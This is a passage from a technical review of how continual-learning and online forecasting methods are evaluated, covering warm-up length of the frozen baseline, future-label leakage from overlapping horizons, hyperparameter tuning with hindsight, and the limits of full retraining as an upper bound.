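Online EWC falls in the last row at farm 4 and in the first row at the other nine farms. At farm 5 it beat naive fine-tuning by only 2 per cent, so nearly all of its large gain over the frozen model came from updating the model rather than from the penalty.

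### How much training the frozen model gets

How the frozen model is trained strongly affects the adaptation benefit, because the model's error is the denominator. Fujimoto and Nishi measured this effect on six public series. Four record the load and temperature of electricity transformers, one comes from sensors in a house, and one contains hourly meter readings from 15 buildings. They used the first half of each series for warm-up and the second half as the test stream.

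The two forecasting models are DLinear, which splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part and forecasts each with a linear map, and a compact PatchTST with two transformer layers. Both forecast a block of future values from a window of recent ones. The updated copy trains on each block only after its forecast for that block has been scored, so no forecast can benefit from training on the values it predicts.

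For the warm-up experiment, they tested both models on three of the six series, giving six combinations. They trained each for between 50 and 50,000 steps, saved it at ten points along the way, and ran two copies from each point through the test stream. One copy stayed frozen, and the other kept learning with a fixed step size. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

The frozen model's test error was U-shaped as the number of training steps increased. With too few steps, the model hadn't finished learning the basic patterns, and with too many, it fitted the warm-up data so closely that it forecast the later data worse. The updated copy's error also rose at both ends, but more slowly, because the updates corrected part of the problem. The measured benefit of updating was therefore larger at both ends than in the middle in all six combinations.

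Two rows of their results show the effect on one transformer series, ETTm2. The figures are adaptation benefits in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three seeds.

| Model | 50 steps | Steps with the lowest frozen error | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 21.0 ± 6.5 | −0.2 ± 1.1 (at 20,000) | 4.6 ± 5.1 |
| PatchTST | 28.7 ± 14.6 | 8.7 ± 8.3 (at 2,000) | 30.6 ± 3.3 |

The same updating method on the same data cuts DLinear's error by a fifth or not at all, depending on when the warm-up stopped. It cuts PatchTST's error by either 9 or about 30 per cent.

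As a hypothetical example, suppose the well-trained frozen model has an error of 0.100 and the updated copy 0.091, a benefit of 9 per cent. If poor warm-up raises the frozen error to 0.150 and the updated error to 0.107, the measured benefit rises to 29 per cent even though the updated model has got worse.

Few researchers would publish a comparison that used a warm-up of only fifty steps. The swing of up to 18.8 percentage points between 1,000 and 20,000 steps is more worrying, because a careful researcher might choose a budget in that range. That is more than the difference between the two optimizers the study set out to compare.

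Some benefits of updating are large whatever the warm-up length. For PatchTST on the house sensors, the benefit was 50.3 per cent after 50 warm-up steps, 49.7 per cent at the best warm-up length and 63.0 per cent after 50,000 steps. Updating probably helped this much because the data run from winter into spring and most of the channels are temperatures and humidities.

Three seeds are too few to establish the whole pattern. Overtraining raised the benefit by 12.4 to 21.9 points with PatchTST, well above the spread between seeds, but by only 1.0 to 4.8 points with DLinear, about the size of the spread. Undertraining raised it clearly in five combinations, but by a negligible 0.6 points for PatchTST on the house sensors. Fujimoto and Nishi conclude that the two-sided pattern clearly exceeds the seed spread only for PatchTST on ETTm2 and on the building meters.

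Even that may overstate the evidence. On ETTm2, PatchTST's benefit after 50 steps is 20 points larger than at the best warm-up length, but the standard error of that difference would be about 12 points, assuming three independent seeds at each length. The explanation for the upper end is also uncertain, because the study didn't test whether the overtrained models had memorised the level and seasons of the warm-up data.

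Fentazi and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same problem. They trained PatchTST on Electricity with their own settings and got a frozen error of 119.6. The published methods start from a model with the same architecture and training period but different training settings, and its frozen error was 4.76, 25 times lower. Adding a simple linear correction cut the first model's error to 5.71, a benefit of 95 per cent, but left the second's at 4.76. Even with the correction, the first model was less accurate than the second was when frozen.

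The same doubt applies to the 2021 wind-farm experiment. He and Sick trained the warm-up predictor for 256 passes over 1,000 samples, or about 8,000 steps, with far less dropout than the full retrain used. A small network trained that long on six weeks of data could well overfit. If it did, part of the 47 per cent benefit of Online EWC came from correcting that overfitting. Repeating the experiment with several warm-up lengths would show how large that part is.

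### Stopping the warm-up early

An experimenter can't fairly use the best warm-up length in the table above, because finding it requires the test data. Fujimoto and Nishi propose instead setting aside the most recent fifth of the warm-up data, training on the rest, and stopping where the error on the held-out fifth is lowest. They hold out the most recent data because it is the best available stand-in for the stream that follows.

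This worked well in their experiment, giving benefits 0.0 to 3.4 points higher than the best warm-up length did. The method often chose a very different length. For DLinear on the building meters, it chose 50,000 steps when 1,000 was best, but the benefit changed by only 1.1 points because the frozen model's error was nearly flat over that range. The largest discrepancy, 3.4 points, was for DLinear on ETTm2. It is small compared with the distortions at the two ends, but larger than the true benefit in that case, which was about zero.

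Because the held-out data never enter training, the frozen model's training data end about 73 days before the stream begins for most of the series and 14 days before for the house sensors. The updated copy starts with the same gap but begins to close it with its first update. Some of the remaining benefit of updating may therefore come from recovering data that an operator would have included in the initial training. Fujimoto and Nishi did not try the obvious fix, which is to find the best number of steps with the held-out data and then train again on all the warm-up data for that many steps.

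The method is harder to use when the warm-up phase is short. A fifth of the wind farm's 1,000 hours is about eight days, or two or three spells of weather, and the warm-up length that suits those days may not suit the following year. The regional-grid study had more data. He and colleagues held out a fifth of 10,000 samples and stopped training once the error on them had not improved for 50 passes. They don't state whether that fifth was the latest stretch or a random selection. With samples 15 minutes apart, a random selection would put nearly identical weather in both parts, and the stopping rule would miss overfitting.

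The choice of data can also distort the benefit, even with a well-chosen warm-up. At one site, Fujimoto and Nishi measured a benefit for PatchTST of 13.5 per cent on the 15 building meters with the fewest gaps and 42.8 per cent on the 15 with the most. They had filled each gap by repeating the last reading, so much of the second figure reflects how well the models forecast filled-in values.

### When the frozen model starts out strong

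So far the frozen model has been a small network with a short history. Many systems now start from a large pretrained model, and a frozen model of that kind is much harder to beat.

Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues showed this on standard image tests in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale* (2023). They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new output layer for each task. This is a weaker sense of "frozen" than in the streaming test, where nothing learns after warm-up. Here only the features (the network's internal description of each image) stay fixed.

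On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, split here into ten tasks, the best of these frozen networks reached 79.5 per cent accuracy. The best published continual-learning result was 63.3 per cent, and training on all the tasks together gave 68.8 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the frozen network had already been trained on a much larger set of images, but a practitioner could have downloaded the same network.

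Updating the features as well could help or hurt, depending on how much the pretrained part was allowed to change. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 75.6 per cent. When Galashov and colleagues made the changes to the pretrained part ten times smaller, it rose to 83.3 per cent.

The test on ImageNet itself was more extreme. A frozen network scored 85.8 per cent, against 66.1 per cent for the best published continual learner, but the frozen network had already learned the labels of the classes that were supposed to arrive one task at a time during its pretraining.

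*A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) used an even simpler method. It averaged the frozen features of each class and assigned every new image to the class with the nearest average. The method reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten steps and beat most continual-learning methods that started from the same pretrained model.

In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also removed the pretraining. They passed the raw pixels through a random transformation, fixed before any data arrived, and trained a linear classifier on the output. When the model saw the data once and classes arrived one at a time, this scored 28.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5 per cent for the best continually trained network and 33.0 per cent for joint training with one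 pass. On CIFAR-10, the random features scored 55.6 per cent and the best method scored 58.9. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that such tests may be too restrictive for any method to learn good features.

*PACE* (2026) built six tests from audio recordings and found that a pretrained network already captured most of the useful information in the first session, so later training could add little. It therefore starts from a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. *PACE* also notes that fine-tuning every layer can degrade general features from pretraining.

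Fixed features do fail when the later data differ enough. In *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a method that kept the features it had learned on the first task scored about 13 and 10 per cent lower than one that kept updating, on two tests made of very different kinds of images. Those figures come from a single run. Galashov and colleagues had found a clearer failure on a task that involves predicting the position of a simple shape, where a network trained from scratch did better than the pretrained one.

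A frozen forecasting model can also follow a change through its inputs if they include recent measurements. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) shows two large pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and MOIRAI-2.0, on a series whose level drifts downward. Both missed the drift at first and then followed it without further training, while a conventional tree-based model did not.

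The wind-farm and regional-grid models can't do this. They receive only the weather forecast and, on the grid, the time and date, so a frozen copy cannot detect that a turbine now produces less power in the same wind. Adding the previous day's output as an input might recover some of the gain from updates without further training. Neither study tests such a model, so part of the benefit they report from adaptation may be due to the frozen model's lack of recent inputs.

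The frozen model is a useful first check when choosing a benchmark. If it scores almost as well as the full retrain, the stream leaves little room for any method to show an advantage, and a ranking of continual learners on it will mostly reflect noise and tuning. The regional grid comes close to this on power forecasts, where the final-month gap between the two was only 0.023, while the standard deviation of the errors across the 95 series was about 0.1. If a method scores between the two, showing that it is better than the frozen model would require comparing it with the frozen model within each series, over more than one month.

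## How can information from the future leak into the comparison?

Most streaming tests replay old records, so the whole stream is on disk before the test begins, and only the rules of the experiment keep later values away from the models. *Leakage* occurs when a model benefits from information that would not yet have existed in real use. It rarely helps all the models equally. The frozen model stops learning after warm-up, so a leak in the update phase lowers only the errors of the models that update, and the difference looks like a benefit of adaptation.

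Future information can enter through the labels, which are the true values used as training targets, or through the settings the experimenter chooses for each method. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any test that turns each stretch of test data into training data for the next is naturally prone to leakage. Score-then-learn evaluation does this, since it scores each sample and then allows the model to train on it.

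### Overlapping forecasts

The wind-farm model forecasts each hour separately, so no two of its samples share a target. Many other models forecast a block of H future values at once, where H is the forecast horizon. If such a model makes a new forecast at every time step, successive blocks overlap.

An example with H = 3, based on one in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024), shows how this causes a leak. At time 5 the model forecasts v₆, v₇ and v₈, and at time 6 it forecasts v₇, v₈ and v₉, where vₜ is the value at time t. The true values for the first forecast are not all known until time 8. In a leaky test, the software still trains the model on all three at time 6, just before the second forecast.

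| Time of the forecast | Values to forecast | Leaky update just before it trains on | Newest complete block at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | v₇, v₈, v₉ | v₆, v₇, v₈ | v₄, v₅, v₆ |
| 7 | v₈, v₉, v₁₀ | v₇, v₈, v₉ | v₅, v₆, v₇ |
| 8 | v₉, v₁₀, v₁₁ | v₈, v₉, v₁₀ | v₆, v₇, v₈ |

In every row, the model has just trained on two of the three values it has to forecast. In general, it has already trained on H − 1 of the H values in each forecast. There is no leak when H = 1, but with a day of hourly values (H = 24) the model has seen 23 of the 24 answers. The inputs of successive forecasts are also nearly identical, so a model that has just fitted one block has most of what it needs to forecast the next.

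Scoring each forecast before learning from it doesn't prevent this leak. The leaky test scores the forecast of v₆, v₇ and v₈ before the model trains on those values, but the next score also includes v₇ and v₈, which the model has already trained on.

He and Sick's wind-farm loop leaks almost no future information. It may leak a little if the farm has to submit its forecasts a day ahead, because the loop applies each update at once, while a real update couldn't change the forecasts already submitted for the next 24 hours. With weeks between updates, this affects few forecasts. It can't affect the prediction error, because no training happens during the evaluation phase.

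### Waiting for the true values

One remedy is to space the forecasts H steps apart. With H = 3, the model forecasts v₆ to v₈ at time 5. At time 8, the software scores that forecast, then trains the model on those values, and the model forecasts v₉ to v₁₁. Fujimoto and Nishi use this protocol for their main results. However, the model updates only once every H steps. With hourly data and H = 24, every forecast also starts at the same hour of the day, so the result may depend on that hour.

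The alternative is to forecast at every step but train only on complete blocks, as in the last column of the table. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027) states that at time t, the newest forecast a model may learn from is the one it made at time t − H. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule by storing a sample for training only when its whole horizon has passed, and it trains the model once every H steps.

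Some software makes forecasts in batches, which makes the rule easier to break. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, give a condition for this case. The model may learn from an earlier batch m when it forecasts batch k only if

$$t_m + B_m + H - 1 \le t_k$$

where t is the last time step before a batch's first target and B is the number of forecasts in the batch. The left-hand side is the time of the last true value that batch m needs.

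The drawback of waiting is that the model always learns from forecasts at least H steps old. At time 6 of the example, v₆ has arrived but v₇ and v₈ have not. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, use v₆ immediately. They fill the places of v₇ and v₈ with the model's own latest forecasts, train on this mixed block, and give the later places less weight. The mixed block leaks no future information, because v₆ is its only new true value. A second, slower stream of updates replays complete blocks.

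It isn't clear that training on partial blocks is worth the trouble. Wang, Xu and colleagues examined methods that train on the part of a block that has arrived and then revise the rest of the forecast. New forecasts that took the same values as inputs were generally more accurate than the revised ones. Revision is also unfair to the frozen model. In batches of 97 forecasts, the most common size in their experiments, the software revises the first forecast 96 steps after making it, but the frozen model can't update its forecast unless the experimenter lets it forecast again from the newer inputs.

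### How much the leak is worth

To check their own software, Fujimoto and Nishi compared a leaky test with a delayed control, using both of their forecasting models on two datasets, ETTh2 (electricity transformer data) and the house sensors. The control forecasts at every step and trains only on the newest complete block. In these four cases the leak raised the measured adaptation benefit by 11.3 to 39.8 percentage points. The effect was largest for PatchTST on ETTh2, where the updated model's error was 24.2 per cent below the frozen model's with the leak and 15.6 per cent above it without.

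The two leak-free protocols also give different results. The benefit was 7.9 to 23.4 percentage points lower in the delayed control than with forecasts spaced H steps apart. Fujimoto and Nishi think this is because the control evaluates forecasts more densely and updates the model H times as often. If the difference falls in the same range for PatchTST on ETTh2, spaced forecasts would give a benefit between −7.7 and +7.8 per cent, and it would be unclear whether updating helps. A reported benefit is therefore hard to interpret without the schedule of forecasts and updates that produced it.

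Much of the literature on online forecasting began with the leaky version. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FSNet, a network with extra components for adapting quickly and recalling recurring patterns. In each round of the test, the model forecasts a block, receives the true answer, learns from it and moves on. This is realistic for H = 1, but the test also included horizons of 24 and 48 steps, for which the full answer would arrive only 24 or 48 steps later. Pham and colleagues were more careful with the settings, which they tuned on the warm-up data, the first quarter of each series.

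Later work adopted the same protocol, including OneNet, which combines two forecasting networks and adjusts their weights as errors come in. Around the end of 2024 several groups objected. Lau and colleagues pointed out that the protocol also makes little sense if the present is taken to be later than the last input. In their example with H = 4, the model at time 10 receives inputs up to time 7 and has to forecast times 8 to 11. On this reading the model doesn't train on future values, but three of the four values it has to forecast, those for times 8 to 10, already exist.

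Zhao and Shen then ran FSNet, OneNet and an updating PatchTST both ways, on five datasets with horizons of 24, 48 and 96. The table shows mean squared errors for two of the datasets at a horizon of 24.

| Model | ETTh2, leaky | ETTh2, delayed | ETTm1, leaky | ETTm1, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 0.584 | 0.763 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 0.173 | 1.335 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 0.245 | 0.455 |

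The leaky error for FSNet on ETTh2 is the one that Pham and colleagues had published, and the delayed error is more than four times as high. Removing the leak also changes the ranking. PatchTST goes from worst of the three to best on ETTh2, and OneNet goes from best to worst on ETTm1. Across all the models and datasets, the delayed errors were on average 107 per cent higher. Zhao and Shen suspect that OneNet does so much worse without the leak because its many parameters make it easy to overfit the newest sample, which is an advantage in a leaky test.

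They interpret the 107 per cent as a sign of drift between the newest complete block and the block to be forecast. The experiment alone can't show this, because the leaky update contains most of the test answers and would lower the error even on a series that never drifts. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of drift from the effect of the leaked answers.

Without the leak, updating a model can be worse than leaving it frozen, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also observed in *Act Now*. Lau and colleagues reran simple updating with delayed answers and separately measured frozen models, which trained once on the early data and then stopped. On ETTh2 at H = 24, the linear model DLinear had an error of 2.269 when frozen and 3.038 when updated. Updating reduced PatchTST's error by 47 per cent, from 5.213 to 2.759, but this was still higher than the frozen DLinear's error.

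### Cases that are harder to spot

By 2026 delayed answers were normal practice in this field, but doubtful cases still turn up. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) lists FSNet, OneNet, TAFAS and SOLID (which retrains selected layers) among methods that have used future labels to some extent. It removes the leak before comparing them. Wang, Xu and colleagues, however, describe TAFAS as training only on values that have arrived and revising only the forecasts of values that haven't, which is hard to reconcile with its place on that list.

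They do find an overlap in COSA, one of the methods in the audit by Fentazi and colleagues. COSA updates on the full targets of the current batch before it forecasts the next one. With H = 96 and batches of 24 forecasts, 95 of the 96 values in the next batch's first forecast would already have been used in training. The leak doesn't explain COSA's lead over its frozen model on ETTm1 in that audit, because the audit released each true value only once it would have been available.

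Information can also leak across the boundary between two phases. A training sample for a block forecaster consists of an input window and the values that follow it. If the software cuts the record into samples before dividing it into phases, the last warm-up samples extend into the update phase. With five input values and H = 3, each sample is eight values long, and up to seven samples straddle the boundary. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) identifies this as a common form of leakage. Here the frozen model benefits too, because its only round of training includes the leaked values. Dividing the record before cutting the samples prevents this leak.

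Labels that summarise a period of time can leak even when nobody is forecasting blocks. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits four public datasets used for tasks such as predicting how a user's listening will divide among music genres. It gives each label a *query time*, when the model has to predict the label, and an *availability time*, by which all the events the label summarises have happened. A model may learn from a label only if the label's availability time is no later than the query time of the next prediction.

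All four datasets leaked future information. In three of them, each label described a single day about five days after its timestamp, but the evaluation software gave the label to the models right after the timestamp. When labels were withheld until they would have been known, methods that reuse past labels scored 3 to 17 per cent lower. The fourth dataset covers trade between countries, and every transaction in a year has the same timestamp. The software processed the whole year's trade before the models had to predict it, so a simple counter with no parameters scored perfectly.

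Recording both times for every label is easy and would catch most of the leaks described so far. In service, any delay in the metering system adds to the wait for a label. If a wind farm's measured output reaches the operator two days late, the model can't learn from it before then, even if its timestamp is earlier.

### Settings chosen with hindsight

Even when a test releases every label on time, information from the future can leak in through a method's settings, such as its learning rate, penalty strength or buffer size. Continual-learning researchers usually choose these by running the complete data sequence once for each candidate, keeping the best, and reporting its score on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, call this the dominant protocol and list many studies that chose settings directly on the test data. An operator can't tune a method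 this way, because the stream passes only once and the settings must be chosen before it starts.

Even if all the candidates are equally good, the best score among them will overstate how good they are. Suppose an experimenter tries 48 settings, the most that He and Sick tried for Online EWC on the wind farms, and the measured error varies between settings purely by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If the variations are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 48 errors will on average be about 11 per cent below the true error. A frozen model that the experimenter trained only once gets no such reduction, so the whole 11 per cent appears as a benefit of adaptation.

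Cha and Cho measured how much this practice contributes to published results. In the first phase of their protocol, they draw 30 random combinations of settings for each method, train each combination on five different orderings of the classes, and keep the best. In the second phase, they apply those settings unchanged to another dataset with the same number of tasks and of classes per task. In one pair, the datasets are two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common. In other pairs, the second dataset is quite different from the first. The experiments took more than 8,000 runs.

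On the tuning data, newer methods generally ranked higher, as their papers had reported. On the second set of ImageNet classes, three of the newest (FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO) did clearly worse than older methods such as WA, BiC and PODNet, and BEEF's training failed completely for some random seeds. DER, which is older than those three, roughly matched FOSTER and MEMO on the tuning data and stayed strong on the new classes, although its network grows with every task. Methods that start from a pretrained network showed a similar pattern. EASE, the newest of those that classify by comparing features, fell well behind the older RanPAC on new data. Cha and Cho conclude that most leading methods fail to reproduce their reported performance.

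The test may be stricter than some uses require, because good settings can depend on the data, and an operator with a long warm-up record could tune on that instead of borrowing settings from elsewhere. The protocol also favours simple methods, since thirty random draws cover two settings much better than they cover six settings. But a practitioner would also find many settings harder to tune, and the rankings changed even between two halves of one image collection. That change suggests the published lead of the newest methods came partly from tuning to one particular sequence.

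### Rehearsing on earlier data

The most recent part of a data stream's past is a closer substitute for its future than a second dataset is. Fujimoto and Nishi used it to choose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They took the held-out fifth of the warm-up data, which they had already used to decide when to stop training, and ran the ordinary score-then-learn test on it at ten learning rates. The rate with the lowest error was then kept fixed for the whole test stream. They call this rehearsal, and they did it separately for Adam and for stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

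The main comparison has 360 cases, one for each combination of six series, two forecasting models, three horizons, two input lengths and five random seeds. The table shows the number of cases in which updating made the model worse than its frozen copy, with the worst adaptation benefit in brackets.

| How the experimenter chose the learning rate | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|
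| A shared default of 0.001 | 174 (−46.5%) | 29 (−21.2%) |
| Rehearsal on held-out warm-up data | 4 (−1.3%) | 7 (−4.6%) |
| The best rate on the test stream itself | 0 | 0 |

At the default learning rate of 0.001, Adam does harm in almost half the cases. After rehearsal, it does harm in about one case in a hundred. The default was too high for both optimizers, but it was further above Adam's safe range than above the simpler optimizer's. At 0.0001, the default in FSNet's code, Adam won 322 of the 360 comparisons, against 45 at 0.001. Someone comparing the two optimizers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which default they copied.

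The last row shows that when the learning rate is chosen with hindsight, on the test stream itself, neither optimizer ever does worse than the frozen model. This is nearly guaranteed, because the ten candidate rates include some so small that the updates barely change the model, and the best of the ten can hardly do worse than that. A study that tunes this way will find that updating is always safe, even if an operator who had to choose the rate in advance would sometimes have done better by leaving the model alone.

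### Can calm data prepare a model for drift?

One objection to rehearsal is that the warm-up data come from before the drift, so a high learning rate may look best while the data are stable and then destabilise the model when conditions change. Fujimoto and Nishi found some cases of this. For gradient descent with momentum, rehearsal chose one of the two highest rates on the list in 14 of the 360 cases, and seven of its choices did worse than the frozen model. Without momentum, some of the rehearsed models diverged on the test stream, with errors growing out of control. They accept that rehearsal can't guarantee that a model will stay stable under drift.

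They also tried a more cautious rule, which takes the smallest rate whose rehearsal error is within 2 per cent of the best. It removed every case in which updating did harm, but it changed 337 of the 360 choices and lowered the benefit by a median of 3.6 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a failure is than a slightly less accurate forecast. The evidence for the cautious rule comes from the same six series that exposed the problem, so the rule might also fail under a stronger drift. Rehearsal is a fair way to choose settings because it uses only what an operator would have, but protection against a bad choice has to come from elsewhere, such as a fallback to the frozen model.

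Rehearsal is impossible for some methods. He and Sick's learner updates only after collecting at least 512 badly forecast hours, but a fifth of the wind farm's warm-up phase is 200 hours. A rehearsal would end before the first update and give every penalty strength the same score.

An experimenter could then follow Cha and Cho and tune on nine farms to test on the tenth. This is realistic, because a company that opens a new farm may well have years of records from older ones. But the tuning records should end before the test stream begins. Neighbouring farms share their weather, so settings tuned on one farm's data from a given spring would already suit another farm's data from that spring. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes the same indirect leak for large pretrained forecasters, whose training data may include related series from the test period. It accepts only forecasts of values that don't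 exist yet. That rules out any leak, but an update phase as long as the wind farm's would take about 14 months to run.

### The same effort and the same cut-off date

Tuning can also make a comparison unfair without any use of future data, if the experimenter tunes one model more than the others. Cha and Cho gave every method 30 draws, however many settings it had. The reference models in a streaming test need the same treatment. If the continual learner gets 48 tuning runs, naive fine-tuning should also get 48, spread over its learning rate and the number of passes per update. The frozen model can use its runs to tune the length of training and the amount of dropout.

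All tuning runs should use data from before one fixed date, and the natural choice is the end of the warm-up phase. The 2026 power study by He and colleagues broke this rule by choosing update settings based on the error over the update phase itself. The full retrain is harder to handle, since an operator who retrains at the end of the update phase could also tune on that phase's data. If a study allows this, the full retrain's lead will include the benefit of better-informed settings as well as that of pooled data. The cleaner comparison fixes the full retrain's settings at the end of warm-up too, and a second version with later tuning can show how much that tuning adds.

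The date has to apply to training data as well. Liang and colleagues object that holding back data for tuning leaves a gap in the stream just before the model starts its updates, and they propose that the model keep learning through the held-back data. In a comparison with a frozen model, that would give the updated model more recent data before the test begins. It is fairer to train every model that starts from warm-up on the held-back data too, once the settings are fixed.

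## What does a full retrain on pooled data show?

A full retrain is a new model trained on the warm-up and update data, shuffled together. Its error on the evaluation data estimates how well the architecture can do when all the data are available at once. The amount by which it beats the continual learner is a rough measure of what the learner lost by receiving the data in sequence.

The estimate from a full retrain holds for one training recipe and, unless the experimenter repeats the retrain, one set of random starting weights. On the artificial data, He and Sick ran 20 full retrains that differed only in their starting weights. The worst had a prediction error 67 per cent higher than the best, so whether a method beats the full retrain could depend on which run it is compared with.

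### Why researchers call it an upper bound

A full retrain on pooled data, or joint training, is usually treated as an upper bound on accuracy because it uses strictly more information than any continual-learning method can (*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, 2023). In *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, Momeni and Liu (2025) treat joint training's accuracy as the ideal and argue that falling short of it has kept continual learning out of practical use.

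The reasoning is sound for a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee that, because the result also depends on the dropout rate, the number of steps and the starting weights. The 2023 analysis avoids this difficulty by studying linear regression, where the joint solution is exact, and it considers only problems that joint training solves efficiently. It therefore doesn't cover cases where drift has made old data misleading.

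For one measure, the fitting error, there is a real bound. If θ* stands for the weights with the lowest possible mean error on the pooled data, then by definition

$$L_{\text{pool}}(\theta^*) \le L_{\text{pool}}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The continual learner's final weights are one such θ. A retrain that found θ* would therefore fit the warm-up and update data at least as well as any learner of the same architecture. It could still have a higher prediction error, because the evaluation data aren't in the pool.

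### The 2021 retrain was not a ceiling

On the artificial data, 1,089 of He and Sick's 1,120 continual learners (97 per cent) had a lower fitting error than the best of the 20 full retrains. He and Sick take this as evidence that their framework accumulates knowledge effectively. But the inequality above means the retrains were also some way from the best fit their architecture allowed. The inequality does not apply to the evaluation data, where only 360 of the learners beat the best retrain.

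The amount of training may be part of the explanation. Both kinds of model made 512 passes over their data, but the learners used batches of 16 samples during updates and the retrains used batches of 32. A learner therefore took twice as many steps for each new sample. With a buffer of 1,000, it would have taken as many steps as the full retrain (about 176,000) after five updates, and a learner could make up to ten updates.

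The wind farms give a clearer sign that something held the retrain back. These are the average fitting errors of the autoencoder, which reconstructs the weather inputs, in hundredths:

| Model | Fitting error of the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 2.165 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.623 |
| Online EWC | 0.635 |
| Full retrain | 1.442 |

Naive fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, fitted the 11,000 hours better than the retrain at all ten farms. At farm 5, even the frozen autoencoder, trained on six weeks of data, did slightly better than the retrain (1.421 against 1.549). Forgetting can't explain these results, because it can only worsen the models that learn in sequence.

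Dropout is the most likely cause. The retrain used 20 per cent dropout, while the learners used either none or 0.5 per cent. Dropout makes the training data harder to fit, with the aim of improving predictions on new data. The power forecasts show this pattern. Online EWC fitted the earlier hours better than the retrain at seven farms, but the retrain had the lower prediction error at eight.

This weakens the earlier result that Online EWC achieved about four fifths of the retrain's improvement over the frozen model. He and Sick tuned Online EWC's settings but report a single dropout rate for the retrain. If a better-tuned retrain had forecast more accurately, Online EWC's share of the improvement would have been smaller. Repeating the retrain with Online EWC's dropout rate and batch size would show how much the difference in settings matters.

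### Six differences and their control runs

Forgetting explains only part of the gap between a continual learner and a full retrain, which has at least six possible causes. An experimenter can isolate each cause with an extra run that changes as little else as possible.

| Difference | Control run | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Access to old data | A new model trained only on what the method still holds at the end: the newest block and any stored samples | The learner's lead over this model is what it gained from its earlier training |
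| Order of the data | Further training from the warm-up weights on all the update data, shuffled, for as many steps as naive fine-tuning takes | Its lead over naive fine-tuning is the cost of learning in blocks |
| Starting weights | Continued training from the warm-up weights on the whole pool | Its distance from the full retrain is the effect of not starting afresh |
| Number of training steps | A full retrain with the learner's step count | Whether either model simply trained for longer |
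| Regularisation | A full retrain with the learner's dropout, weight penalties and stopping rule | Whether these settings favoured one model |
| Tuning | A full retrain with as many tuning runs as the learner had | Whether the reference was weaker than it needed to be |

Running all six for every method would take a lot of compute. The first and third matter most because they test whether the learner's old weights are worth keeping and whether a new model is the right standard, both of which the usual interpretation of the gap assumes.

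Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Step Out and Seek Around*, provide an example of the first. They divided the ImageNet training images at random into ten equal parts and gave them to a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one part at a time. At the tenth stage, the models had the following accuracies:

| Model | Training data at the tenth stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Newest part only | 50.0 |
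| Naive fine-tuning | Newest part only | 59.9 |
| iCaRL, a replay method | Newest part and 20,000 stored images | 62.1 |
| Full retrain | All ten parts | 77.3 |

The ten-point lead of naive fine-tuning over the new model comes entirely from the weights it inherited. The exact control for iCaRL would be a new model trained on the newest part and the 20,000 stored images. Since a new model trained on two full parts reached 61.1 per cent, that control would probably score between 50 and 61 per cent. Replay therefore did better than training a new model on the same stored data, but after ten stages it scored only about as well as a new model trained on two parts together.

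Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, isolated the effect of data order. They further trained two existing driving planners, networks that choose a car's path, on logs of real driving divided into seven groups of scenarios. The sequential runs used the groups one at a time. The joint runs started from the same weights and processed the same number of samples, but shuffled all the groups together. The table gives scores in simulated driving, where higher is better, for one way of updating each planner.

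| Planner | Before any update | After sequential training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Training in sequence caused most of the damage, but joint training still didn't improve on the original planner. Li and colleagues therefore call their joint runs "references, not upper bounds". The 56 test scenarios are too few to tell whether joint training did any harm, but they show that a gap between a learner and joint training doesn't mean the new data were worth learning from.

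### How much of the gap is forgetting?

Hess and colleagues split the gap between naive fine-tuning and the full retrain into three parts by adding two intermediate models, the ensemble that can't forget and a model that keeps training on all the data so far. They divided each dataset at random into four chunks, so the data distribution doesn't drift. After the last chunk, they froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features, using all the data. The scores therefore measure the quality of the features, not the finished model.

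| Data and training method | Naive fine-tuning | Ensemble | Continued training on all data | Full retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.6 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.8 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 69.4 |

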